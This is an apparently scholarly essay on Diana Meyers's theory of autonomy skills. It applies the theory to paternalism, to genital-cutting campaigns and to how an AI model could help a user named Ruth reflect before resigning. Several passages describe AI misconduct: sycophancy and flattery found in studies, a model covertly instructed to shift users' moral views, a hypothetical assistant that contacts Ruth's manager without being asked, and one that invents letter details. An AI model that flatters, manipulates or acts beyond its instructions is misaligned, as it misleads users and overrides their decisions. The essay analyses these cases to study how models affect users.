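Health campaigns against female genital cutting tried to teach a conclusion instead of strengthening people's reflective skills. Officials in several countries told people about bleeding and infection and expected them to stop. Many families took the warnings seriously and had a nurse do the cutting. By the end of the 1980s, trained midwives performed 36% of the cuttings in Sudan, and by one estimate doctors and nurse-midwives eventually performed about 58% of those in Egypt. The parents had reasoned competently from the new facts, but they still wanted their daughters cut so that they could marry.

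But overriding people can sometimes widen their options. A mother who privately doubts the custom but fears the neighbours may welcome a ban, because she can blame the law. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, notes that coercion is often the best way to secure an opportunity that depends on what everyone does. Her example is compulsory vaccination, which protects the chance to live without rubella. She also discusses the philosopher Clare Chambers, who argues for a ban on breast implants because a woman can't easily escape the expectation of large breasts while other women are buying implants. Such a ban doesn't give anyone practice in deciding, but it may let a woman act on a decision she has already made.

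Genital cutting also differs from the wife's resignation because the person cut is usually a child, and her mother decides. Hopgood, in *Modernity at the Cutting Edge*, describes it as a seeming paradigm of "hard paternalism", in which outsiders intervene regardless of the wishes of the people involved. But a government that stops a mother from cutting her daughter is protecting the daughter from someone else's decision. It can do this without denying the mother's autonomy, just as a court can stop a violent husband without denying his. Cultivating the mother's skills may work better than a ban, and it respects her more, but her right to run her own life doesn't give her a right over her daughter's body. Meyers's model case is therefore more useful for showing how to strengthen skills than for showing whose answer to accept.

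### What people learn when others defer

The fourth premise is too strong. People learn from acting on their own wishes and living with the results. If the wife resigns, hates the new city and works out why, she will get harsh but useful practice in introspection. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people develop their faculties by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. A policy of leaving people alone gives them plenty of choices to make.

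Deferring leaves skills weak mainly when it spares a person from deciding. If the wife has already compared the alternatives and just wants someone to type the letter, she has practiced deciding. She gets no practice if she asks for the letter to avoid thinking about it and everyone around her obliges. Unused skills weaken, and her husband has made decisions for her for years. A friend who obliges her once does little damage compared with the effect of nobody in her life ever asking what she thinks.

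With these corrections, the argument supports a more modest policy. When someone's wish on an important matter seems to rest on little reflection, there is good reason to offer her help in reflecting, but not to require it. Overriding her wish may still be justified to protect other people, and deferring to it is often fine.

### Whether cultivating is steering in disguise

If Meyers is right that women with stronger autonomy skills submit to oppressive practices less often, someone who wants women to give up such a practice could teach them those skills as an indirect way to bring that about. The theory's value neutrality would then be little comfort, because the educator would know in advance what most of the women would decide.

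Foreseeing a result is different from aiming at it. A teacher in a dictatorship may expect that children who learn to read will come across banned pamphlets, but she hasn't steered them towards any particular opinion. The test is how she responds when a student disagrees with her. Meyers passes this test in principle, since she accepts that some women will reflect and keep the practice, and says we are far from the consensus needed to conclude that none of them does so autonomously.

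She also says openly that she wants the help she describes to involve neither endorsing cutting nor resigning oneself to it. If an educator tells her students the same thing, they can discount her questions, whereas people seldom notice that a form was on top of the pile.

The objection applies more strongly to the choice of questions. The programme that asked women to empathise with grieving families drew their attention to the strongest reason against cutting. As Meyers describes it, the exercise did not also ask them to imagine an uncut daughter whom no family would accept as a bride, which women in those communities had good reason to fear. An exercise can engage a skill and still lead to one answer, and this one comes close to persuasion. The programme on sexuality was more open, because the organisers couldn't know what each woman would find when she examined her feelings.

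A cultivator can guard against this by asking questions that could lead either way. If she asks the wife what she would miss about her job, she should also ask what she is looking forward to. The cultivator's own hopes will still affect which questions she thinks of. Few people can remove that bias by themselves, which is a reason to let the person being helped choose some of the questions.

Meyers's prediction is also uncertain, because nobody has shown that improving women's introspection or imagination in general makes them resist oppression, and the Tostan evaluation measured neither skill. Some women who reflect carefully will find that they were right to want children, or that they prefer their mother's religion to their university friends' politics. An educator who is surprised by these answers but still counts them as successes is not steering the women.

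### Whether calling someone unskilled invites others to overrule her

Khader's objection is about how people in power could use a theory of autonomy. The usual principled argument against coercing an adult for her own good is that it violates her autonomy. If autonomy partly consists of having decent opportunities or equal standing, as on Oshana's theory, then oppressed people lack part of it by definition, and the argument protects them less than it protects the privileged. Worse, forcing new opportunities on them could count as increasing their autonomy. Khader quotes a 2018 collection whose editors report that some people do infer from such theories that women's "bad" choices need no respect.

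Khader thinks feminists should care about this even if they approve of the goal, because outsiders often misjudge what people will lose from a change. Narayan's Pirzadi women, for instance, veil partly because they live on income from a shrine, and that income depends on their visible purity. A reformer who closed the shrine would impoverish them. Khader also imagines Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and hides her anger at work. From the outside, she resembles Benson's student. But Lydia may be doing this knowingly, because clients and colleagues would otherwise think her less competent.

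Khader argues mainly against theories that build social conditions into autonomy. In a footnote, she treats Meyers and Friedman separately, because on their theories oppressed people lack autonomy only when nobody encouraged them to reflect or imagine, which is a contingent fact about their upbringing. But she adds that any theory on which oppressed people have less autonomy can lend support to coercing them. Fewer people lack autonomy on Meyers's theory, but it is riskier in one respect. It places the deficit in a woman's own abilities rather than in her circumstances, as Oshana does, and this sounds very like the old prejudice that women need someone to think for them.

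Defenders of the theories Khader attacks have offered several replies. Oshana says that social conditions, not philosophers' concepts, reduce oppressed people's autonomy. Khader answers that philosophers can choose among reasonable concepts and should consider how people will use them. Stoljar proposes giving women opportunities to depart from oppressive norms without forcing them to. Khader asks why a theorist who considers these opportunities part of autonomy should object to imposing them. Catriona Mackenzie, who distinguishes several dimensions of autonomy, bases protection from coercion on rationality instead. Khader finds this ad hoc, because it adds a concept merely to avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

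Meyers can make a claim similar to Mackenzie's, with better grounds. The right to make one's own decisions can rest on a low threshold, such as Narayan's, which any normal adult meets if she has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody is coercing her outright. Above that threshold, differences in skill would affect only what help we offer. We already treat reading this way, offering lessons to adults who read badly without taking away their library cards. Khader herself wants a sharp line between social conditions and the ability to deliberate, and a theory of skills preserves that line.

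The reply protects people as long as those who use the theory remember the threshold, but doctors and officials who hear that a group of women has weak autonomy skills may forget it. One practical safeguard is to describe what a person hasn't yet considered, such as a transfer, instead of rating her as unskilled. Another is to offer the same help to everyone who faces a similar decision, including men. A counsellor who asks the wife what she wants from the move should ask her husband too, since he may have accepted the new job without asking himself what he wanted.

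## How an AI assistant could exercise each skill

Ruth, a hypothetical user, works in a public library. She asks an AI assistant to write her resignation letter and explains that her husband thinks she should stay at home. She gives no other details, including what she thinks herself.

No published work appears to apply Meyers's skills to AI assistants, so the replies below are a reconstruction of what her theory would recommend. Some work on AI comes close to doing this. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) takes a model of how people make decisions with machine-learning systems and adds an earlier stage, in which people develop the skills that autonomy requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites feminist philosophers on autonomy, including Catriona Mackenzie. Meyers's list is useful because it names separate skills, which an assistant can ask about one at a time.

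### Three replies to one request

A deferring assistant writes the letter: "Dear Ms Hall, I am writing to resign from my post at the library. My last day will be 30 June. Thank you for so many happy years." It may offer to make the tone warmer. Ruth gets the letter she asked for in a few seconds, but the assistant made up the detail about happy years.

An assistant that overrides Ruth replies, "I don't think you should give up your job because your husband wants you to. I have written to your manager asking for shorter hours instead." Shorter hours might suit Ruth well, but the assistant is acting on a guess about her marriage.

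A cultivating assistant might write: "Here is a draft you can send. You've told me what your husband thinks, but not what you would like. If you've already decided, the letter is ready, but I can also help you think it through first." Ruth gets her letter without having to answer any questions. The assistant makes no claim about her marriage. It points out that she hasn't said what she wants, and she can tell it or ignore the remark.

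### A question or action for each skill

Suppose Ruth wants to think it through. An assistant could ask or do something to exercise each of the seven skills on Meyers's 2014 list and the interpersonal skills from *Gender in the Mirror*.

| Skill | What the assistant asks or does |
|---|---|
| Introspection | "When you picture handing in the letter, what do you feel first?" |
| Communication | "Which friend has seen you both at work and at home? You could ask her what difference she notices." |
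| Memory | "Have you spent a long stretch at home before? What were the good weeks and the bad weeks like?" |
| Imagination | Mentions unpaid leave, shorter hours and her husband cutting his own hours, then asks her to describe an ordinary Wednesday under any that interest her |
| Reasoning | "If your husband told you tomorrow that he didn't mind either way, which reasons for leaving would you still have?" |
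| Self-nurturing | "Suppose that in a year you think you chose wrongly. What would you do next, and who would help you?" |
| Volitional | Once she has decided, rehearses with her the conversation she dreads most |
| Interpersonal | Asks whether colleagues have the same trouble with the library's hours, and offers to help them write a joint request |

An assistant shouldn't ask anyone all eight questions in a row, because they would feel like a form, and people fill in forms quickly. With Ruth, it could sensibly start with the question about reasons, because she has mentioned only her husband's view, but her answers should determine what it asks next. If she says she would feel relieved but can't say why, she could spend longer on introspection.

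The assistant can do part of the work without taking over the skill. Ruth may not know that she could ask for unpaid leave. The assistant can mention it, but she still has to imagine living that way. For communication, the best help is to suggest that she talk to a friend who has known her for years, since the assistant has read only a few sentences about her. The assistant should also offer to rehearse hard conversations with her, whatever she decides. If Ruth keeps her job, the hard conversation may be with her husband, and if she leaves, it may be with a manager who begs her to stay. Offering to rehearse only one of these would favour one decision.

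Suppose Ruth works through several of these questions. She remembers her parental leave as the best year of her life. The only thing she would miss about the library is one colleague, whom she can go on seeing. She would want to be at home while her daughter is small even if her husband didn't mind either way, and she knows she may later have to return on lower pay. Then she sends the letter. If she has the skills Meyers describes and has used them well, she is fully autonomous in resigning, even though her husband also wanted her to resign. Another woman in her position could think just as carefully and keep her job, and the assistant should treat both conversations as successes.

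The conversation may also fail to help Ruth reflect. She might answer every question with what her husband would prefer. The assistant could say once that it still hasn't heard what she would like. After that it should leave her with the letter, because her right to resign doesn't depend on how well she reflects.

### Socratic questioning as a method

Most of the entries in the table are examples of Socratic questioning, which means asking questions that lead a person to examine her own reasons, without supplying the answer. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates compares himself to a midwife, because he helps other people give birth to ideas. The educators Richard Paul and Linda Elder sort such questions into six types. Ruth's case could produce one of each:

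- Clarification: "What does staying at home mean to the two of you?"
- Assumptions: "What are you both taking for granted about who looks after the house?"
- Reasons and evidence: "What tells you that the present arrangement isn't working?"
- Viewpoints: "How would your sister see this?"
- Consequences: "What would happen to your pension?"
- Questions about the question: "Do you need to decide about the job, or about how you share the housework?"

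*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes MAIKE, a chatbot for student essays that uses Paul and Elder's question types. The system picks one of six categories before it composes a question, which limits the question's form. Its standing instructions are to respond to the student's actual reasoning, stay with one question at a time, leave room for reflection, and occasionally sum up what is settled and what remains open. In a separate mode, it helps the student plan a revision but doesn't write any of the new sentences.

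Designers also have to choose the order in which the assistant exercises the skills. *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (2026), in its account of questioning in therapy, summarises a four-stage scheme in which the person states a claim, evaluates the evidence for it, considers counterarguments, and explores alternatives. This order suits essay writers, who usually have a claim to defend, but Ruth may not have one yet. If the assistant began by asking for her position, she would probably give her husband's and then feel bound to defend it. It would be better to start with memory and introspection, and leave counterarguments until she has said something of her own.

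*Critical Inker* (2026) shows how much the method depends on whether there is a right answer. Its writing assistant finds the invalid arguments in an essay, ranks them by seriousness, and then questions the writer until she notices each mistake herself. It is instructed to direct her "subtly". This is reasonable for logic, because an invalid argument is invalid whoever wrote it, but there is no such list of mistakes for Ruth's life. An assistant that privately drew one up and used questions to steer her towards it would be slowly overriding her. The risk is real, since *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a supposedly neutral "ethics dialogue coach" that was instructed to shift people's moral ratings through its questions.

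### A system that questions its own questions

One way to catch leading questions is to have a second program examine them before anyone sees them. Holub, Ryymin and Alves (2026), in *Reflecting in the Reflection*, built something similar for schools, where teachers have little time to write good questions for reflection. Their system runs two agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions, in a loop:

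1. A human teacher enters a topic and, if she likes, the key concepts, the pupils' level and her class materials.
2. The first agent, which plays a trainee teacher, drafts one question and explains it in at most five sentences.
3. The second agent, which plays the trainee's coach, doesn't rewrite the draft. It asks a single question about it, for example about its clarity or depth.
4. The trainee revises the draft and explains the changes.
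5. The third and fourth steps repeat until the coach returns a fixed phrase of approval. The human teacher can then use the result, edit it or start again.

Giving the coach information about the pupils and materials and letting it decide when to stop worked better than running a fixed five or ten rounds. Very long exchanges tended to drift or make the question too complicated. The loop also produced deeper and more relevant questions than the same model did in a single attempt. A stronger language model judged these comparisons, so they don't show that pupils reflect more on the better questions.

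An assistant could run the same loop before it writes to Ruth. If the first agent drafts "Won't you miss your independence?", the second could ask which answer the wording encourages, and the first might then revise it to "What would you miss, and what would you be glad to leave?" Both agents may be the same model and share the same biases, so this check could catch some leading questions but miss others.

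The stopping rule can't carry over unchanged, because in that system a program decides when the work is good enough. Ruth should be able to end the questions at any point without explaining why. The assistant should also stop if she has stated a reason of her own and considered an alternative, or if she has begun to repeat herself.

An assistant should help less as a person's skill grows. Teachers call this fading, and *Thinking Is Not Writing* also aims for students to learn to ask themselves the questions. When Ruth first asks about a big decision, the assistant might ask her to picture an ordinary Wednesday. Some months later, when she is considering a course, it could ask what she would want to know before deciding. If she then describes an ordinary Wednesday without a prompt, she has learned to raise the question herself, and next time the assistant can just do what she asks. Fading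 requires some record of earlier conversations, which Ruth may not want the company to keep. Without one, the assistant can ask whether she has a way of thinking through such decisions and let her begin.

### The proposal for a Socratic assistant

Philosophers proposed an assistant of this kind before the technology was ready. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, ask how AI could make people better at moral decisions. They reject letting a machine decide for us because people disagree about which moral theory it should follow, its errors would go uncorrected, and moral progress would stop if nobody were left to dissent. They are also dissatisfied with a milder proposal, in which the user ranks her values and the machine recommends whatever fits them. She can accept its advice without understanding it, so if the machine broke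 down she would decide no better than before. It also wouldn't give her any reason to question the values she entered.

In their own proposal, the user offers a solution, the program questions it, and the user decides what to do. The program would check her facts, ask what she means by unclear terms, point out logical errors, and tell her how her view compares with the main ethical theories and with common opinion. It would also warn her when hunger, tiredness or noise might be affecting her judgement, and advise her on how to carry out her decision.

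Lara and Deckers aim at better moral judgements, whereas Meyers is concerned with what a person really wants, so their projects only partly overlap. Lara and Deckers' program would give Ruth plenty of practice in reasoning and some help with acting on her decision, but little help with introspection, memory or self-nurturing. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), Lara deliberately restricts the assistant to intellectual abilities. He would give it no human or animal form and no techniques for imitating the user's feelings, because she might become attached to it and then be easier to manipulate. That rule is sensible for the assistant's manner, but Ruth's own feelings are evidence about what she wants. An assistant that discussed only facts, definitions and logic could help her build a sound argument for a life she dislikes.

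Lara also adds a function missing from the earlier paper, practice in imagining how other people think and feel, perhaps with virtual reality. This could help someone like Meyers's macho male. Ruth, who has reported her husband's view and left out her own, may need it less than anything else on the list.

### Critics of the neutral questioner

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) objects that Lara and Deckers never specify what kind of reasoning the assistant should follow. The assistant has to judge whether an answer is good enough or needs another question, and an instruction to "be rigorous" is too vague to guide that judgment. Meyers's list partly addresses this for personal decisions, because it includes things a person should have done before she decides, such as considering feasible options, but it sets no standard for when she has done them well enough.

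Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, think the neutral assistant is a poor copy of Socrates, who had a point of view and was not "a neutral librarian". They would replace it with several AI mentors, such as a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, who would argue with the user and with one another. The user would remain in charge. This could help someone whose friends all share one norm. Ruth could hear one mentor argue for devoting herself to her family and another for earning her own money, and neither would pretend to be neutral. The plan suits people who enjoy debate, though. Volkman and Gabriels accept that it might make moral improvement harder and think making things harder is the philosopher's job, but someone who is tired and has a letter to write could reasonably disagree.

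It may also be hard for an assistant to stay neutral by asking only questions. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, support the Socratic model but notice that a pointed question can work as an assertion. Ruth can tell what the speaker thinks from the question "Are you sure you want to give up your career?" Some of the sample questions in the original proposal also work this way, such as "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" A plain statement can also get someone to think if she treats it as something to test.

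Landes and colleagues think the important question is whether the user treats the machine as an authority or as a source of inspiration. If a man tells his friend that it is raining, she has to trust him, but if he points out of the window, she can see the rain for herself. An assistant should likewise direct people to things they can judge for themselves, but they will look only if they think it is worthwhile. It therefore needs enough credibility for Ruth to consider its questions, but not so much that she waits for its verdict, which is hard to design for.

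Other researchers doubt that questions alone are enough. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared different personas for a moral assistant with 360 participants. The Socratic persona did well overall but unevenly across six dimensions, while a persona modelled on a virtuous person was more balanced. The paper recommends using the virtuous persona by default and switching styles when, for instance, the user is anxious. This fits Meyers's view that people need encouragement as well as scrutiny. However, an assistant that presents itself as a model of virtue may invite more deference than one that asks questions.

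*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini and colleagues, 2024) criticises assistants that work from a fixed set of values, since people's values change and they often can't state them. It suggests a language model that infers a person's values from her past views and decisions. Such a model could support Ruth's memory by reminding her that she complained of boredom during a long holiday. But it could also tie her to an old version of herself, even though the authentic self in Meyers's theory changes as a person uses her skills. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) offers a partial solution, in which a personalised adviser reasons with the user, shows her the gaps between the values she states, the values she aspires to and what she does, and leaves her to decide how to close them.

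Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, assesses such proposals by whether they work, whether they respect autonomy, and whether they hinder people's natural moral skills. The last test matters most for a cultivating assistant, because an assistant could respect all of Ruth's decisions and still leave her unable to decide on her own.

### Whether an AI can be the outside challenger

Benson's student needed to meet someone who didn't share her norm about looks. Such outsiders are central to Andrea Westlund's theory, in which autonomous people are prepared to answer for their commitments. Westlund writes in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* that she was never much tempted by the idea of a "true" self. In her view, a person makes a motive her own by taking responsibility for it.

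The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Westlund's theory with two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. Only the one who is prepared to listen and respond to outside criticism, even if it doesn't convince her, counts as autonomous. Critics consider this test too weak because someone who has thoroughly embraced an oppressive norm will often defend it with confidence, so the quality of the challenge matters a great deal.

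Westlund doesn't expect people to debate every opponent. As Meyers reports in Veltman and Piper, some challenges are irrelevant, some challengers overstep, and a person may answer with a story or an example instead of an argument. On this view, Ruth could answer the assistant by telling it about her grandmother's kitchen, or she could object that a computer program shouldn't be questioning her.

An AI assistant has some advantages as a challenger. It has no stake in Ruth's household, doesn't gossip with her neighbours, and can describe ways of life that nobody in her town has tried. Its challenges can also be useful even if it doesn't believe them. Landes and colleagues imagine a scientist whose colleague always jokes that she has botched her statistics. One day the joke makes her check, and she finds a mistake. A sentence from a language model can prompt someone to check in the same way.

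But answering to someone is a relation between people who can make claims on each other. Westlund's autonomous person sees herself as one responsible self among many. Ruth doesn't owe an assistant an explanation, and it won't be hurt or let down if she gives a bad one. Mackenzie similarly holds that a person can go on regarding herself as entitled to make her own decisions only if other people recognise that entitlement. Recognition from her husband would be worth more to Ruth than recognition from a program. Volkman and Gabriels say their own AI mentors remain tools, closer to books than to real mentors.

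The challenges may also be poor, because an assistant trained to please will tend to raise weak objections and accept weak replies, as Meyers feared would happen in private dialogue. Making it contrarian may not help. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) found that people in group discussions reasoned about as well with a contrarian AI teammate as with none, and slightly better with a supportive one.

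An assistant can therefore confront Ruth with a perspective that her circle lacks and let her practise a reply. This is useful if it prepares her to talk to her husband, her sister or a colleague, but it would be a loss if she came to explain herself to the assistant instead of to them.

### What companies tell their assistants to do

In an August 2025 post about what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI considered a question close to Ruth's, from a user who asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. It wrote that ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer but should help the user think by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. This is very close to cultivating, but that user asks for a verdict, whereas Ruth has asked for a letter. People who have let someone else decide are likely to come with a task, because the question seems settled to them.

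The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, tell the assistant not to flatter users. They allow it to push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, as long as it respects the user's final decision. An assistant that followed this rule could tell Ruth that resigning may harm her pension and then write her resignation letter. This protects her right to decide, but the warning is a brief attempt at persuasion and gives her little practice in working out what she wants.

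Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses dependence more directly. It accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just supply it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. The constitution also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

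Under this rule, Ruth can certainly rely on Claude to type her letter, but it is less clear whether she can rely on it to help her avoid a decision. The rule also depends on what she *would* endorse on reflection, so it has the same problem as endorsement theories of autonomy. The Deferential Wife, after reflecting, might gladly endorse an assistant that never asks what she wants. Under Meyers's theory, we would also need to ask how well she can reflect.

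Anthropic and OpenAI have both built Socratic questioning into products for students. Anthropic's learning mode for universities, introduced in April 2025, responds to a problem by asking how the student would approach it. OpenAI's study mode, introduced that July, combines Socratic questions, hints and prompts for self-reflection. Students choose these modes because they know they are trying to learn. Ruth doesn't think of her resignation as an exercise, so she would never switch one on. An assistant that cultivates autonomy skills therefore has to offer this kind of help in an ordinary conversation.

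### Why training on approval favours deferring

Written rules compete with training, which commonly rewards the answers people prefer. Suppose that a hundred users in Ruth's position each compare two replies, the letter alone and the letter with a question about what they would like. Eighty have thought the matter over and find the question slightly irritating. The other twenty would benefit greatly from it. A simple comparison records which reply each person prefers but not how strongly, so the letter alone wins by eighty to twenty even if all twenty see the benefit immediately. Most of the twenty won't see it in time, because it comes months later, after the developers have collected the ratings.

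Even people who benefit may not enjoy the process. Lara concedes that giving up beliefs under questioning will often be unpleasant, and that only people who value an examined life will take part. Landes and colleagues observe that such an assistant goes against the expectation that technology should make choices easier. People are also poor judges of what has helped them. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) found that students using a standard assistant felt they understood a great deal, even though they had learned the least.

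OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too agreeable. The company later explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The same pressure applies in the resignation letter case, because deferring to people, like flattering them, pleases them immediately.

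With Ruth's permission, a developer could contact her six months later and ask whether she is glad she had the conversation. This would catch benefits that take time to appear, but like other endorsement tests, it would give a passing result for a wife who has settled into deferring to her husband.

A better signal would measure what Ruth can do. When she faces another decision, the developer could check whether she thinks of more than one option unprompted, gives reasons that don't merely repeat someone else's, and can tell what she wants from what other people want for her. These observations reflect Meyers's skills more closely than a satisfaction score does, but they are slower and more expensive to collect, and they favour articulate people, just as a doctor's interview does. Human raters could apply the same criteria to transcripts more cheaply, although a transcript shows only what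 Ruth can do with help.

The training signal must not depend on whether a woman decides to keep her job. If raters believe that women should keep their jobs, they may see more reflection in conversations that end that way, and the model will learn to steer women toward that choice. Developers could check for this by having raters score conversations with the final decision hidden, or by comparing the scores of women who resigned with those of women who stayed after similar reflection.

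Rewarding a model whenever people examine their reasons would lead it to question users who only want a letter, so developers would also have to subtract some reward each time a user says that she has already decided. The right penalty depends on how often a question helps and how often it merely delays the user, which developers can't learn from the ratings they usually collect. To find out, they would also have to follow people through some of their most private decisions, and many people would have good reason to refuse.

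## What experiments show about assistants and people's own skills

Suppose an assistant asks Ruth to describe an ordinary Wednesday after she leaves the library. Researchers could assess the assistant's behaviour by checking whether this was a useful question. They could assess how much Ruth reflects while using the assistant by checking whether she pictured the day or just typed "fine" and copied the letter. Or they could wait until she has to decide something else without the assistant, and check whether she pictures the result unprompted. Only this last check would reveal transfer, meaning that a person keeps a skill practised with a tool when they no longer have the tool.

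Good results on an assistant's behaviour, or on people's reflection while they use it, don't show that anyone's skills have grown. An assistant can ask excellent questions that people ignore, and people can think hard when a program prompts them but stop when it doesn't. Behaviour is easier to study than reflection or transfer, because one program can simulate the user and another can grade the replies. To study transfer, researchers need real people who will take a test without the assistant, preferably months later.

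### How assistants treat simulated users

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that they expect to support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future through their own actions. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault on a list.

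| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks something but leaves out a crucial fact | 24.2% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes that the model become, say, a romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for help with a problem, but not for the answer | 33.5% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
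| Correct Misinformation | Sends a dense paragraph that contains one false statement | 39.6% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Has an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with money or another ordinary benefit | 42.1% |

In the "Defer Important Decisions" test, a model scores well by handing the decision back to the user, so "defer" does not mean doing as she says. Models did this so reliably in early trials that Sturgeon and colleagues made the test harder by having each user argue that the model should decide, for example because she was under stress. Anthropic's models then averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. A typical reply expressed some hesitation and then recommended an action.

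The low score for Encourage Learning is surprising, because these users had asked the model not to give them the answer. Models usually explained the method step by step and then stated the answer at the end, which neither built the users' skills nor followed their instructions. Sturgeon and colleagues suspect the cause is training on question-answering, where a direct answer counts as success.

Newer models did better on some behaviours and worse on others. Twelve of the older models scored under 10% on asking clarifying questions, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%. On social boundaries, some Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, but the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1%. They tended to steer people with unusual values back towards ordinary benefits, which is a mild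 form of overriding. An assistant like this might leave the decision to Ruth but still treat an unusual reason for resigning as a mistake.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. A model judged whether the assistant in each conversation did something helpful or avoided something harmful. Assistants did the helpful thing in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful thing in 53.1%.

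The models did worst on learning and skills, where they did the helpful thing 45.9% of the time and avoided the harmful one only 16.3% of the time. For agency and purpose, the figures were 56.0% and 43.9%. On seven criteria about imposing the model's own judgement on a user's plans, no model avoided the harm in any conversation, which may be partly because the criteria are too strict. ImpactBench also includes criteria adapted from HumanAgencyBench but scores them differently, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show whether models have improved.

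One of its conversations resembles Ruth's case. A simulated user was torn between a secure but stagnant job and a better one in a distant city, where housing would cost more and she would see less of her family and friends. GPT-5.6 Terra first cultivated her skills by offering a way to compare the two jobs and asking whether she could afford the move and whether she could reverse it. When she grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it gave this up and wrote, "Turn down this offer." After she challenged this, it admitted that it had sounded too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs.

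These figures don't measure how often assistants fail in ordinary use. The simulated users had instructions to keep pushing, and reviewers judged that about 71% of a sample of conversations put the model under significant or extreme pressure. Experts also disagreed about what counts as a failure. On four criteria that several of them marked independently, pairs gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time.

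The results for teenagers are more troubling, given Meyers's view that people learn autonomy skills mainly while growing up. In tests of whether models do a user's thinking for her, models were 26.7 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps to try alone when the user was a teenager than when she was an adult, and 10 points less likely to encourage her to reflect on her own reasoning. Averaged across all criteria, however, models did slightly better with teenagers.

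*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared responses from 11 AI models with human advice from popular Reddit answers and professional advice columns. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the humans did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts in which Reddit readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. Reddit voters can be wrong and probably reflect American norms, but an adviser who almost never disagrees gives people little reason to examine their conduct.

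### What people do with an assistant in ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to classify 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for potential "situational disempowerment", where a conversation could lead a person to believe something false, make value judgements that are not really her own, or act against her values.

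Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software. In the worst cases, people repeatedly asked "what should I say" over dozens of exchanges, and Claude wrote complete romantic messages for them, sometimes telling them how many hours to wait before sending. Some people who sent such messages regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

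In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This supports the worry that training on approval favours deferring. However, conversations in which users showed signs of having acted against their values, often by expressing regret, received far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer. On prompts that invited Claude to take over a decision, picking the answers this model favoured did not much change how often replies were disempowering.

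The study provides little evidence about skills, partly because Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person in a situation, not by what she is able to do. By their definition, someone who can write her own message but sends one that misrepresents her is disempowered, while a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has GPS is not. They do count the loss of a skill if a person needs it to see her situation accurately, judge what matters to her, or act on that judgement. Meyers's autonomy skills clearly meet this condition, but nobody can see them decline in a single conversation.

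It is also hard to tell from one conversation whether the person had already thought about her decision. If Ruth asks for a resignation letter and sends it unchanged, she may be letting the assistant and her husband run her life, or she may have been thinking about resigning for a year. Sharma and colleagues therefore write mostly about potential loss of autonomy, and the 8% may include people whom Claude served well.

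### Whether people reflect more while using an assistant

As the last section mentioned, Eleftheriou and colleagues found that students who used an ordinary chatbot felt they understood a lot although they had learned the least. The experiment had 85 participants, mostly university students, in four groups of about 21. One group used the ordinary chatbot, and the others used versions that made them do more of the thinking:

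- In the explain-back version, the chatbot gave an answer and then asked the student to put it into her own words.
- In the contrast version, it offered counterarguments and plausible wrong answers for the student to deal with.
- In the guided-hints version, it broke the problem into steps, asked about the next one, and gave the solution only on request after the student had made an attempt.

All participants spent a few minutes learning an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes on a logic puzzle about weighing coins, then answered a question that a researcher graded. On the concept, none of the three versions reliably beat the ordinary chatbot after Eleftheriou and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. On the puzzle, guided hints reliably beat it by a wide margin (*d* = 1.14). The other two versions also did better on the puzzle (*d* = 0.70 and 0.74), but with groups this small,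 these differences could be due to chance.

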